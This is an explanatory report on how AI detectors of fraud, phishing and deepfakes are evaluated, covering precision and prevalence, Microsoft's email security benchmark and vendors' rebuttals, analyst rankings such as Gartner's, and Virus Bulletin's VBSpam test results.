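# What independent evaluation of defensive AI products would require

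## What do AI detectors of fraud, phishing and deepfakes do, and what does it mean for one to work?

AI detectors of fraud, phishing and deepfakes are software products that sort an organisation's incoming payments, messages, images and calls into those to let through and those to stop or check. Banks, online shops, employers and public agencies buy them from specialist firms or from the card networks and software companies they already use. Sellers advertise figures for accuracy, attacks stopped or money saved, and buyers often have little other evidence. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 36 detectors of fake images, notes that outsiders rarely verify the accuracy figures of commercial services.

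### The products

A bank uses a fraud detector at the moment a customer pays. The card network passes the transaction to the bank that issued the card, which must approve or decline it almost at once. Visa sells these banks a service that examines up to 400 attributes of each transaction and returns a risk score. According to the trade publication PaymentsJournal, the score runs from 1 for the least risky payment to 99 for the riskiest, and reflects factors such as the amount, the time of day and whether the customer has used that shop before. Each bank writes its own rules for which scores to decline.

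A mail filter does similar work on messages. Phishing is mail meant to trick the reader into giving away a password or money. Microsoft's filter for business mail distinguishes ordinary spam, phishing and "high confidence phishing". By default, spam goes to the junk folder and phishing goes to quarantine. High-confidence phishing always goes to quarantine, and recipients can't release it themselves but can ask an administrator to release it.

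Deepfakes are images, videos or recordings in which AI has created or replaced a person's face or voice. Someone opening a bank account from home may have to film their face, and a detector scores how likely the face is to be synthetic. A detector in a call centre can do the same with a caller's voice. Other services check uploaded pictures one at a time. Deshmukh and colleagues tested five of these, from Neural Defend, Reality Defender, Sightengine, TruthScan and Hive AI.

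### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector's score has no effect until someone chooses a threshold, the score at which the detector blocks or flags an item. Stripe, which processes payments for online shops, gives each payment a score from 0 to 99. According to its *Transaction risk prevention*, 65 or above counts as elevated risk and 75 or above as high risk, and by default Stripe allows elevated-risk payments and blocks high-risk ones. Stripe is now moving its customers away from that single cut-off. Its *Risk setting and risk controls* describes a menu where the shop picks "maximize protection", "balance risk and revenue" or "maximize revenue", and the software sets the thresholds accordingly.

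Moving a detector's threshold reduces one kind of error and increases another, without making the model any better at telling fraud from legitimate transactions. Microsoft's *Enable and Configure the Spam Confidence Level Threshold*, a guide to an older mail server, explains that a threshold set too high lets spam in and one set too low catches mail from legitimate senders.

Once a threshold is set, each item has one of four outcomes. The detector flags a bad item (a true positive, TP) or misses it (a false negative, FN), and it flags a legitimate item (a false positive, FP) or does not flag it (a true negative, TN). To count these outcomes, a tester needs the ground truth, meaning the correct verdict on each item. For payments, banks often confirm fraud only weeks later, after the cardholder has disputed the charge.

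Most of the published figures are ratios of the four counts:

- The **detection rate** is TP / (TP + FN), the share of bad items that the detector flags. Researchers also call it recall.
- The **false alarm rate** is FP / (FP + TN), the share of legitimate items that it wrongly flags.
- **Precision** is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that really are bad.
- **Accuracy** is (TP + TN) divided by the number of all items, the share of verdicts that are right.

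Tests of face checks use other names for the errors, APCER for attacks accepted as genuine and BPCER for genuine users rejected as attacks.

A fraud team notices a detector's precision, the share of flagged items that are bad, because it spends its day reviewing flagged items. Customers are affected by the false alarm rate, which is the share of good items that get flagged. Neither figure can replace the other, and the relationship between them depends on prevalence, the share of all items in use that are bad.

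### Why prevalence matters

If *p* is the prevalence, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \, D}{p \, D + (1 - p) \, F}$$

The numerator is the share of all items that are bad and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all items that are legitimate but flagged.

We can apply a hypothetical detector, with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%, to payments at two fraud rates from the research literature. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested fraud detection on 16,140 payments from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, 5.04% of them fraudulent. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) used a well-known set of 284,807 card payments, 0.173% of them fraudulent.

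| Per 100,000 payments | 5.04% fraudulent | 0.173% fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 5,040 | 173 |
| Frauds flagged | 4,032 | 138 |
| Legitimate payments flagged | 950 | 998 |
| Precision | 81% | 12% |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 99.0% |

Both columns describe the same detector. Four in five of its flags are right in the left-hand column, compared with about one in eight in the right-hand column. Its accuracy is still slightly higher in the right-hand column, because nearly all the payments there are legitimate and the detector leaves 99% of legitimate payments unflagged. A product that never flagged anything would be even more accurate there, at 99.8%.

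The 5.04% is also not Coinbase's live fraud rate, because Tan and colleagues kept every confirmed fraud but only a sample of the legitimate payments, a sensible choice when fraud is scarce. Company policy kept them from publishing the live rate, so outsiders cannot work out the system's precision in use. Many other test sets also contain a large share of bad items, and the same caution applies to them. The test set in *PhreshPhish* (2025), a collection of real phishing websites, is 46% phishing. *PhreshPhish* also includes versions with prevalences from 5% down to 0.05%, and all four detectors tested performed worse as phishing pages became rarer.

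Prevalence can even reverse the ranking of two detectors. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several. The ensemble looked better on the benchmark, but its false alarm rate was 9.4 times as high. If 1% of images were AI-generated, its precision would be 13%, against 57% for the single detector.

A product with low precision can still be acceptable. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, work through a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of legitimate calls. If one call in a thousand is an attack, the defence raises about eleven false alarms for every attack it stops. That may be tolerable if each alarm means a call back before a large transfer, but not if it means cutting off routine calls. In their example, reducing the interruptions from 1% to 0.1% of legitimate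 calls raises precision from 8% to 47%. Checking only high-value requests also raises precision, because attacks are more common among them.

### Summary scores, and "99% accurate"

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random bad item a higher score than a random good one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC is convenient for comparing models because it does not depend on how common bad items are. But it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no bank could accept.

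A product can also have an excellent AUC and still, as set up, miss most of what it is there to catch. Deshmukh and colleagues gave each of 36 detectors the same 100 pictures, 79 fake and 21 genuine, and counted a picture as flagged if it scored at least 0.5 out of 1. TruthScan had the second-highest AUC, 0.923, which means its scores ranked fakes above genuine pictures quite reliably. But it flagged only 28 of the 79 fakes, because the rest scored below 0.5. A lower threshold would presumably help, though a buyer would need correctly labelled pictures to choose it. TruthScan raised no false alarms, but 21 genuine pictures are too few to tell a false alarm rate of 1% from one of 10%.

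For their main ranking Deshmukh and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which draws on all four outcomes at the chosen threshold. With *D* and *F* as before, *p* for the share of bad items in the test and *q* for the share of all items that the detector flags, it equals

$$\text{MCC} = (D - F)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for one no better than chance and negative for one that does worse than chance. On a set of 100 pictures, 79 of them fake, a program that always answered "fake" would be 79% accurate but have an MCC of 0. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, answered "fake" almost every time. It flagged 71 of the 79 fakes and all 21 genuine pictures, for an accuracy of 71% and an MCC of −0.15. The MCC handles unequal classes much better than accuracy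 does, but it still depends on prevalence. The payment detector in the table above has an MCC of 0.79 in the left-hand column and 0.31 in the right.

So "99% accurate" could describe the detector whose flags are wrong seven times in eight, and it would be roughly true of a product that does nothing. Ho and colleagues ask anyone who makes such a claim about deepfakes to state four things: which generators made the fakes, how the channel altered them (a video call compresses the picture, for instance), which threshold was used, and what prevalence was assumed. A buyer who knows the detection rate and the false alarm rate at that threshold can calculate the precision they would get at their own prevalence.

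That calculation assumes that frauds and honest payments will keep looking like those in the test. Prati and de Faria prove that the detection rate and the false alarm rate do not depend on prevalence, while precision does, and so does accuracy unless the detector is equally good on both classes. Their proof covers only changes in the proportions of fraud and honest payments. Once attackers change their methods, the detection rate itself is out of date, and no formula can correct it.

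### Three claims that marketing runs together

A seller who says a detector works may mean that it separates good items from bad ones in a test set, that it stops attacks in use, or that the buyer loses less money. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

The measures above all concern separation. When Mastercard announced an AI upgrade to its payment scoring in 2024, it cited "initial modelling" in which fraud detection rates rose by 20% on average and by up to 300% in some cases. These figures describe performance on data before general use, and Mastercard gave no false alarm rate with them. The 300% figure also reflects a low starting rate, since detection can quadruple only where the old system caught a quarter of the fraud or less.

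Ho and colleagues point out that even a perfect deepfake detector prevents nothing if the warning arrives after the victim has sent the money, or if the victim ignores it. Attacks also fail for reasons unrelated to the detector. An attempted impersonation of a Ferrari executive ended when the employee on the call asked a question that only the real executive could have answered. If a detector had been running, its seller might well have counted the case as a success. Ho and colleagues therefore want tests to include a control group without the product, and to credit the product only with the difference between the two groups. If 90% of attacks fail with the detector and 70% fail without it, the detector accounts for 20 percentage points.

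Figures for "fraud prevented" seldom come with such a control. Visa credits its scoring service with preventing $30 billion of fraud a year, but nobody disputes a charge that never went through, so the total can include honest purchases that the bank refused. Tan and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to learn from their system's mistakes. They could see the frauds it had let through but not which blocked payments were legitimate, so they had to estimate those from similar payments that had gone ahead.

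Catching a larger share of frauds doesn't necessarily save more money, because frauds differ in size. One version of the system that Tan and colleagues built, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score payments, caught a share of frauds 5.0 percentage points higher than a conventional model did. Measured by value, its share was 7.6 points lower, because it caught more of the small frauds and missed large ones. False alarms also cost money. In the right-hand column of the table, the detector refuses about seven honest payments for each fraud it stops. If a stopped fraud saves $100, the product pays for itself only where turning away an honest customer costs less than about $14, before staff time and the licence fee. The shop that buys the detector also bears most of the loss from frauds it misses. Stripe tells shops that they remain responsible for the payments they accept, including any that turn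 out to be fraudulent.

Mastercard's *AI is helping banks save millions by transforming payment fraud prevention* (2026) makes all three claims within a page. It describes more precise scoring, reports that 83% of respondents said AI had significantly reduced false positives and customer losses, and adds that 42% of card-issuing banks had saved more than $5 million in attempted fraud over two years. Both figures come from a survey of 300 payments executives. They are evidence of what buyers believe about AI tools in general and do not measure any product.

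### Adaptive attackers and independent tests

An adaptive attacker observes how a product responds and changes the attack accordingly. For example, a thief whose $900 payment fails may try $400 from another device, and keep whatever gets through. Attackers differ in how much they know and can spend, but none of them behaves like a fixed test set, whose items are chosen beforehand and stay the same whatever the detector does.

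A test is independent, or third-party, if a body that neither makes nor sells the product designs the test, runs it and reports the result. A vendor that picks the samples, tunes the threshold for the test or can withhold a poor score still influences the reported result, even if another organization publishes it.

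## What evidence do vendors and industry analysts offer?

Sellers of detectors mainly offer buyers figures from their own customers' traffic and good rankings from analyst firms such as Gartner, which advise organisations on what technology to buy. Email security has an unusually full public record of both. In July 2025 Microsoft began a quarterly comparison of its own business mail filter, Defender for Office 365, with rival products, and several rivals have published their own figures in response. Microsoft's comparison isn't a third-party test, since it sells one of the products, but it explains much of the method, which readers need in order to interpret the results.

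### How Microsoft's benchmark works

An organisation that gets its mail through Microsoft 365 can buy a second filter to run before or after Defender, Microsoft's own filter. A secure email gateway filters mail before it reaches Microsoft's servers, so Defender scans only what the gateway lets through. An integrated cloud email security (ICES) add-on scans mail after Defender has filtered it and removes some of what Defender let through.

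Microsoft evaluates gateways by counting the threats they miss. Its first report compared seven gateways with Defender, using threat signals from organisations that used each gateway to calculate how many threats it had missed per 1,000 protected users. If a gateway removed a message shortly after delivery, Microsoft did not count it as a miss, but it applied a stricter rule to Defender and did count such messages. The third report, *From transparency to action*, published in March 2026, gave gateways no such allowance and counted any threat that a product had not detected before delivery as a miss. Its comparison covers "high-severity" threats, a term that Microsoft's posts do not define.

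Microsoft measures an add-on by the messages it moves to other folders through the Microsoft Graph API, an interface that lets outside software work on a customer's mailboxes. Microsoft counts each moved message as a catch, and as a duplicate catch if Defender had already marked it as spam or malicious. It then expresses the add-on's contribution as a percentage of Defender's own total catch. An uplift of 0.13% therefore means that for every 10,000 malicious messages Defender caught, the add-on caught another 13.

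The fourth report appeared in June 2026 and covers February to April. Microsoft found that Defender had missed 59% fewer high-severity threats than the next-best product, a gateway. That works out at about 2.4 misses by the gateway for each one by Defender. The add-ons contributed little except against promotional mail, as the averages from all four reports show:

| Report | Extra promotional mail caught | Extra spam caught | Extra malicious mail caught | Defender's share of malicious mail removed after delivery |
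|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 20% | 0.51% | 0.30% | not given |
| December 2025 | 9.4% | 1.65% | 0.50% | 45% |
| March 2026 | 13.7% | 0.29% | 0.24% | 70.8% |
| June 2026 | 16.85% | 0.28% | 0.13% | 96.03% |

The first row is not comparable with the rest because Microsoft changed its method in the December report, *Clarity in complexity*, after talks with partners. Some add-ons copy each message or send it back through Microsoft's servers, so the same threat could be counted as a catch by both products even when Defender had blocked it. Microsoft corrected for this and began to include Defender's own removals after delivery, a feature called zero-hour auto purge. Yet the four-quarter averages that Microsoft published in June (15% for promotional mail, 0.68% for spam and 0.29% for malicious mail) are simple means of all four rows. *Latest Microsoft Defender email security benchmarking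 insights* (Lefferts, 2026) continued the series in September.

### Whose verdict counts as the truth

In this benchmark, Microsoft decides which messages were malicious. It describes its data as real threats "observed in the Microsoft ecosystem" and names no outside source for those judgments.

This affects gateways and Defender differently. When a gateway lets a phishing message through, Defender examines the message next and may catch the mistake. Where Defender works alone, its mistakes come to light only if Microsoft revises its verdict, perhaps because a user reports the message. A malicious message that Microsoft never recognises as malicious isn't counted as a miss for any product.

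Suppose a gateway and Defender each let through 10 of every 100 threats. Defender runs behind the gateway and recognises nine of the ten threats the gateway let through, so Microsoft records nine misses for the gateway. Where Defender works alone, Microsoft later recognises only five of the ten threats Defender let through, so it records five misses. Defender then appears to miss 44% fewer threats than the gateway, although both missed the same number. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell how large this effect is in the real data, so the 59% can't establish that Defender is the better filter, though it may well be.

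Dividing by users is also a problem because it adjusts for an organisation's size but not for how often criminals attack it, and an organisation may pay for a gateway because it attracts a lot of attacks. If 1,000 users receive 10,000 threats in a year and their filter stops 99%, it misses 100. If another 1,000 users receive 30,000 threats and their filter stops 99.5%, it misses 150. The second filter looks worse per user even though it stops a larger share of threats. A detection rate would avoid this, but calculating it would require a count of all the threats that arrived, including those the gateway stopped before Microsoft could see them.

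Microsoft divides what an add-on catches by everything that Defender caught, much of which was presumably easy to catch, so any add-on's contribution looks small. A buyer would rather know what share of the remaining threats the add-on removes. If Defender catches 10,000 malicious messages and an add-on finds 13 that it missed, the uplift is 0.13%. Those 13 messages are 65% of the remaining threats if Defender missed 20 in total, but less than 3% if it missed 500.

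The four posts give no false alarm rate for any product. The closest measure is a category of "non-malicious" messages that add-ons moved. Microsoft says these moves could be false positives or could reflect customers' preferences.

Microsoft competes with the companies it grades, but it also has partners among them or their competitors. It reported in March that four such companies (Darktrace, KnowBe4, Cisco and VIPRE) belong to a programme that connects their products to Defender. Microsoft also uses the results to plan its own products. The add-ons helped most with promotional mail, and Microsoft is now building a Promotions folder into Outlook, which will be on by default once it is generally available.

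### What the rivals replied

Check Point objects that Microsoft's benchmark omits the main function of its filter, which Microsoft classes as an add-on. According to Check Point's *Prevention Before the Inbox*, the filter connects to Microsoft 365 much as an add-on does, but it holds each message for analysis and quarantines malicious ones before delivery. Microsoft counts only messages that an add-on moves through the Graph API after they arrive, so a product that stopped every threat before delivery would score zero.

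Microsoft's definition of a catch supports the objection. The changes it described in December addressed double counting and Defender's later removals, but neither change credits an add-on for a message it stopped before delivery. However, Check Point doesn't show what its score should have been. It doesn't report how many messages it quarantined or how many of those Defender had let through. A buyer can therefore disregard the low score, but has no reason to assume that the product deserves a high one.

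Proofpoint, which sells a gateway and an add-on, opens its reply, *Seeing the Full Picture*, by asking why anyone would believe a vendor's comparison of itself with others, and answers "you shouldn't, but the data is still valuable". It then presents a benchmark that mirrors Microsoft's. The company pooled 696 assessments, run between July 2025 and April 2026, in which organisations used its product alongside their existing filter. It counted the advanced threats that its own filter recognised and the existing one had missed. It found 408 a year per 1,000 users behind Microsoft, 505 behind Google, 494 behind Barracuda, 455 behind Mimecast, 320 behind Trend Micro and 238 behind Cisco. Trend Micro and Cisco therefore did better than Microsoft in Proofpoint's figures, although no gateway did better than Defender in Microsoft's benchmark.

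Proofpoint leaves itself out of its table because its own verdicts serve as the ground truth. It reports missing about one threat in every 5 million messages. If 1,000 users together receive 5 million messages a year, that would be one miss a year, compared with 408 for Microsoft. But Proofpoint finds Microsoft's misses by running a second filter over the same mail, and it doesn't mention a second filter that checks for its own. The sample of 696 organisations also isn't random, because all of them were trying out a replacement for, or an addition to, what they had. Some were presumably unhappy with it.

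The two companies also differ on how much a second filter adds. Proofpoint reports that, for the median customer, 27.1% of the threats it blocked had got past Microsoft, while Microsoft puts the average contribution of add-ons at 0.13%. Much of that gap could come from how they count. Microsoft counts messages and divides by the number Defender caught, while Proofpoint matches "unique threat IDs" and divides by the number it caught itself. A crude campaign that sends 10,000 copies of one message may therefore count 10,000 times in Microsoft's total and once in Proofpoint's. Proofpoint's figure is also for a gateway that inspects all incoming mail, whereas Microsoft's is for add-ons that work on the mail that remains after Defender filters it.

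Microsoft announced in March that Defender removes an average of 70.8% of malicious email after delivery, and credited add-ons with the other 29.2%. Whatever the merits of its other criticisms, Proofpoint is right that these figures leave out malicious mail that neither Defender nor the add-ons recognised. The two figures add up to 100%, so they can only be shares of what one or the other removed. Proofpoint adds that removing a lot of malicious mail after delivery means a lot of it reached people first.

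Microsoft's numbers leave that possibility open. In December the add-ons' 55% of removals corresponded to an uplift of 0.5%, so Defender's 45% would be roughly 0.4% of its total catch. In June the add-ons' 4% corresponded to 0.13%, so Defender's 96% would be roughly 3%. The calculation is crude, because each figure is an average over several vendors and the two may not cover exactly the same messages. If it is roughly right, Defender was removing several times as much mail after delivery in June as in December. It may have become better at finding its earlier mistakes or made more of them.

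Trend Micro was more polite, calling Microsoft's method "a step forward" before describing the merits of its own product. It cites a 27% rise in the threats it detected between 2023 and 2024. The number of threats detected depends on how many attacks arrived as well as how good the filter is.

### The outside review

Microsoft asked SE Labs, a British company that tests security products, to review the benchmark's method. In a statement in the first report, SE Labs founder Simon Edwards welcomed the use of real threats. He thinks buyers need both live data and laboratory tests, because live data shows how products cope with the full range of everyday threats, while a laboratory can write its own attacks to probe a particular feature or a novel technique.

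SE Labs' *Why Independent Testing Matters More Than Ever in Email Security* says the laboratory's feedback helped Microsoft shape the method "with an eye on fairness, transparency, and usefulness". SE Labs describes reviewing the approach, but doesn't claim to have checked Microsoft's verdicts on individual messages, recalculated the results or chosen which products to include. Microsoft has since changed its definitions, and its later posts mention discussions with partners and customers but no further review by SE Labs. The review is a reason to think the original design was reasonable, but not that the 59% figure is correct.

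Virus Bulletin, an independent laboratory, has since begun to measure what add-ons contribute. Its *VB ESA* (2026) covers two products tested on top of Microsoft 365 in August 2026.

### How analysts make their rankings

Check Point answered Microsoft's benchmark by citing Gartner, and many vendors advertise their place in analyst rankings. The best known is Gartner's Magic Quadrant, a chart that places the vendors in a market by "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision". Those that do well on both are "Leaders". Gartner's *FAQ* on Magic Quadrants lists 15 weighted criteria. One is the quality of the current product or service, and a few others, such as customer experience and innovation, relate to product quality indirectly. The rest concern the business, including its viability, pricing, marketing, and sales and geographic strategies. A company with an average filter can be a Leader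 if it is strong on other criteria, though how strong it must be would depend on the weights.

A companion report, Critical Capabilities, deals with the products themselves. Gartner's analysts choose three to seven typical uses for a kind of product and the capabilities that matter for each. They then rate every product on every capability from 1 (poor) to 5 (outstanding). If *s* is the rating on a capability and *w* its weight for a given use, with the weights adding up to 1, the product's score for that use is

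$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

Gartner's *FAQ* on Critical Capabilities defines a score of 3 as "good", meaning that the product generally meets requirements, and a 4 as "excellent". Analysts assign these scores, which can't be converted into detection rates, so the gap between a 3.5 and a 3.0 doesn't measure how much more one product detects than the other.

Neither FAQ describes a test in which Gartner runs mail or any other traffic through the products. Gartner refers instead to "a broad set of data sources and analyst expertise". Vendors once had to supply customer references, but Gartner dropped this requirement in April 2021, according to *Gartner Cancels Customer References From Magic Quadrants* (Rockhold, 2021). The change removed a source of bias, since vendors tend to nominate satisfied customers, but it also made Peer Insights, Gartner's site for user reviews, more important. Reviewers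 know whether a filter is easy to run and whether it keeps quarantining invoices, but they can't judge its detection rate well because they can't report phishing that nobody noticed.

In 2026 Gartner published an Emerging Market Quadrant, its newer format for younger markets, on deepfake detection. The format uses up to eight weighted criteria to assess a vendor's potential to disrupt the market and its potential to execute. Gartner's *Navigate Emerging Technology Markets With Confidence* defines "market shapers", the top category, as the companies most likely to drive substantial change. Gartner may rank startups separately from established companies, as it did here, and in July 2026 Reality Defender (2026) announced that it was a market shaper in the startup edition. The label is a forecast of a company's influence on its market and does not measure how many deepfakes the company's detector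 catches or how often it flags a genuine face.

The format began in 2024 as a pilot covering generative AI. According to Carlton (2025), in *Understanding Gartner's New Emerging Market Quadrant (eMQ)*, the pilot drew on a questionnaire of about 25 questions that vendors answered about themselves, the analysts' own research, and reviews on Peer Insights. For generative AI, Gartner also used public leaderboards of model scores on shared tests. Such leaderboards would be useful for deepfake detectors too, if they tested commercial products and not just research models. Gartner did not allow marketing campaigns about the results during the pilot, but that restriction had evidently lapsed by the time Reality Defender issued its press release.

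Forrester, another large analyst firm, scores similar things to Gartner in rankings called Waves. Windows Central's *Microsoft earns high marks for email security* describes an older Wave in which Microsoft was a leader, with high scores for strategy and the top mark for incident response, threat intelligence, and endpoint detection and response. These features matter to a security team, but a filter can have all of them and still miss a lot of phishing.

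KuppingerCole, a European firm, rates vendors for product, innovation and market leadership, and combines these into an overall rating. The September 2025 edition of *Email Security* (Kuppinger, 2025) rates 14 vendors, including Check Point, Microsoft and Proofpoint. Darktrace and Abnormal, two of the best-known add-on makers, appear only in a list of "vendors to watch". The report's market analysis explains how gateways and add-ons work and what features buyers should look for, but gives no measured detection rates. Cisco, one of the 14, offers the report on its website.

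### What vendors pay for

Many people in the industry suspect that vendors buy their positions in Gartner's reports, which Gartner denies. It says that vendors pay nothing to be included in its research and that being a client does not affect a vendor's position. Gartner sends the inclusion criteria for a new report to all candidates at the same time. A vendor that dislikes its placing cannot withdraw, as Gartner (2025) explained in a post on Magic Quadrants, so weak results stay in. This is an advantage over any scheme in which vendors can suppress a bad score.

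Vendors pay Gartner for advice, and the same analysts may both advise vendors and rank them. Gartner (2025) separates "strategic advice" from "evaluative research". Gartner says analysts in advisory sessions are not allowed to discuss forthcoming research or tell a vendor how to improve its position.

People outside Gartner give a more mixed picture, though their accounts are old. In *The Gartner Tax and Magic Quadrants*, Rich (2013), a former Gartner analyst, insists that vendors can't directly buy a rating and that analysts' pay doesn't depend on what vendors spend, but concedes that money can influence the process. Strategic Sourceror (2018) quotes an analyst-relations specialist who said that paying vendors could get weekly feedback from the analyst who compiles their Magic Quadrant.

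Gartner's current rules forbid the crudest form of such help, but they allow its analysts, who talk to thousands of buyers, to tell vendors in general terms what those buyers want. Gartner itself offers this as the reason to become a client. A vendor that hears this regularly can build the features its future assessor considers important and describe them in the right words.

The vendor NetScout sued Gartner over a Magic Quadrant, and the Connecticut Supreme Court sided with Gartner in 2020. Even a completely independent ranking would not measure a product's detection rate unless the analyst had run the product against known attacks. Otherwise, the analyst has to infer the rate from what vendors and customers say, and customers often rely on the vendor's figures.

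### Two verdicts on the same products

Check Point's reply to Microsoft quotes scores from Gartner's December 2025 Critical Capabilities report on email security. For "core email protection" (protection against incoming threats), Check Point came first of 14 vendors with 3.49. Darktrace was second with 3.34, Abnormal fifth with 3.19 and Microsoft joint eighth with 3.15. Microsoft's benchmark suggests nearly the opposite, because Defender came out ahead of the gateways and the add-ons contributed almost nothing against malicious mail.

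Neither company need be dishonest for this to happen. An add-on can be a better filter than Defender and still add very little to it, because the two will mostly catch the same messages. If Defender's detection rate is *D*, the largest possible uplift, from an add-on that catches everything Defender misses, is

$$\frac{1 - D}{D}$$

If Defender catches 99.8% of malicious mail, even a perfect add-on could catch only the remaining 0.2%. An analyst who ranks products on their own and an engineer who ranks them by what they catch after Defender could therefore reach different orders and both be right. Microsoft also doesn't count what Check Point stops before delivery. Gartner's information ran to 3 October 2025, while Microsoft's uplift of 0.13% comes from February to April 2026.

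The Gartner scores are also closer than the ranks suggest. Abnormal in fifth place and Microsoft in joint eighth are 0.04 apart, and all four products fall between "good" and "excellent". If a capability had a weight of 20%, changing its rating by one point would move the total by 0.2, more than the gap between Check Point and Darktrace. Gartner also scores several uses in each report, so a vendor can choose which one to advertise, and Check Point quotes one where it came first.

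Even if both are sincere, Microsoft may be wrong about which messages were malicious, and Gartner's analysts may be wrong about which product protects better. To settle the matter, someone would have to run the products on the same mail and judge the results using labels from neither vendor.

### What each kind of evidence can support

An analyst ranking can help a buyer draw up a shortlist. It is reasonable evidence that a supplier will still exist in three years, has customers similar to the buyer and offers the features a security team needs. Gartner describes the Magic Quadrant as a starting point and advises against relying on it alone. A company's position in a Magic Quadrant is very weak evidence of how well its product detects threats. Its position in an Emerging Market Quadrant is weaker still, since that ranking mostly concerns what a company may do in future.

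Vendor data can show that particular failures occur. If Proofpoint can produce phishing messages that Defender delivered, and the customer agrees that they are phishing, then Defender missed them, whatever Proofpoint's motives. The same goes for another vendor's gateway when Defender catches phishing messages that it let through. Such data can't support a ranking, because each vendor sees its competitors' mistakes far more clearly than its own. Trends within one vendor's data are somewhat more reliable, as long as the definitions stay the same.

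The method is more useful to a buyer when run on the buyer's own mail. Proofpoint recommends a side-by-side trial of this kind, and its conditions are sensible for any vendor, including Proofpoint. All products should cover the same dates. The buyer should be able to export the raw records and see every missed, blocked and removed message from the first day. Vendors should also separate what their software caught from what their staff removed by hand, since a sales team has an incentive to improve the product's results during a trial. If the buyer's own staff then judge the messages on which the products disagree, and a sample of those on which they agree, the trial can estimate false alarms as well as misses, though only for one organisation over a few weeks.

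Live mail also has an advantage over any fixed test set, because its attacks come from real criminals who adapt to filters. But they have the most reason to adapt to the filters that protect the most inboxes. A less common add-on may catch what Defender misses partly because few attackers have tried to get past it yet, and it could catch less once enough customers buy it.

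## What do independent tests of phishing filters show?

Independent laboratories run several filters on the same attacks and decide for themselves which items are malicious, rather than relying on a vendor's verdict. Virus Bulletin's quarterly VBSpam test is one of the fullest public records for email. Most products named in it score above 99.8%, but some well-known products have scored below 50% in other organisations' tests. Much of that gap comes from how each tester chooses the attacks.

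### How VBSpam works

Virus Bulletin tests filters with real mail from criminals and bulk senders. Much of it comes from spam traps, addresses that nobody uses for correspondence, so almost anything that arrives there is unwanted. Outside organisations such as Project Honey Pot supply live feeds of spam, and Virus Bulletin also runs its own traps. According to its *VBSpam methodology*, the laboratory never writes emails for the test, even to imitate attacks aimed at a particular person. The legitimate mail consists of newsletters that people have signed up for and messages from email discussion lists.

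The laboratory forwards each message to every product as soon as it arrives, because filters are quickly updated to catch new campaigns and a delay would make the test easier. It first has to rewrite the recipient's address, which can break the digital signature that shows which domain sent the message. Each product then rejects the message or returns it, with or without a spam mark. Virus Bulletin also times how long each product takes to return legitimate mail, since a filter could catch more spam by holding everything until others had identified it.

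Staff later review the messages and discard unsuitable ones. Vendors can dispute individual verdicts, but Virus Bulletin makes the final decision. A vendor in the public test normally can't withdraw once the official period has begun.

Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, describe the June round, which ran for 16 days in May. It used 97,781 spam messages, 1,177 legitimate emails and 53 newsletters. Of the spam messages, 11,004 contained a link to a phishing or malware site and 3,461 had a malicious attachment. Each product's final score is

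$$\text{score} = C - 5W, \qquad W = 100 \times \frac{f + 0.2\,\min(n,\; 0.2N)}{L + 0.2N}$$

*C* is the percentage of spam detected, and *W* is a weighted false alarm rate, also in per cent. The product wrongly flags *f* of the *L* legitimate emails and *n* of the *N* newsletters. A newsletter counts a fifth as much as an ordinary email because people disagree about which newsletters are spam, and the formula counts flagged newsletters only up to a fifth of *N*.

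Zoho Mail, for example, caught 99.385% of spam in June and flagged two newsletters but no ordinary mail. Its *W* was therefore 100 × 0.4 / 1,187.6, or 0.034%, and its score was 99.217. Wrongly flagging one ordinary email lowers the score much more than flagging a newsletter. It takes off 0.42 points, as much as missing 412 spam messages.

A product earns the VBSpam award if it scores at least 98 and delivers mail reasonably quickly. The higher award, VBSpam+, requires a detection rate of at least 99.5%, no false alarms on ordinary mail, no more than 2.5% of newsletters flagged, and faster delivery. Neither award has a separate requirement for phishing. A product with no false alarms could have missed 1,955 spam messages in June and still earned the basic award. If all of those had been phishing, it would have missed 18% of the phishing messages in the test. The equivalent figure for VBSpam+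 is about 4%. The phishing detection rate, which Virus Bulletin publishes separately, is therefore more useful than the awards to buyers worried about phishing.

The legitimate mail is the weaker part of the design. It is mostly in English, whereas the spam is in many languages. Its discussion-list messages also don't much resemble the mail that attackers imitate. The attacks that Răileanu and Luca highlight in June included a fake notice about a Danish web domain sent through the office software Jira, a purchase order from a business account that had probably been hijacked, and a letter about a salary adjustment. A filter that blocked every genuine purchase order and Jira notice might lose few points, because such messages would seldom appear on a discussion list.

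### Why scores near 100% can't rank products

The table compares the June round with the March round, which Răileanu and Luca ran in February on 63,143 spam messages. Bluepex was not a public participant in the March round.

| Product | Score, March | Score, June | Phishing caught, March | Phishing caught, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoSpamProxy | 99.929 | 99.988 | 99.92% | 99.99% |
| SEPPmail | 99.978 | 99.982 | 99.87% | 99.97% |
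| Bitdefender | 99.979 | 99.982 | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| N-able Mail Assure | 99.771 | 99.974 | 99.85% | 99.95% |
| N-able SpamExperts | 99.773 | 99.974 | 99.85% | 99.95% |
| FortiMail | 99.892 | 99.950 | 99.83% | 99.95% |
| Coro | 92.759 | 99.925 | 75.07% | 99.84% |
| Bluepex | – | 99.898 | – | 99.87% |
| Zoho Mail | 98.025 | 99.217 | 99.08% | 99.52% |
| Rspamd Premium | 96.133 | 92.118 | 98.36% | 94.14% |
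| Rspamd (open source) | 72.848 | 51.594 | 78.24% | 54.81% |

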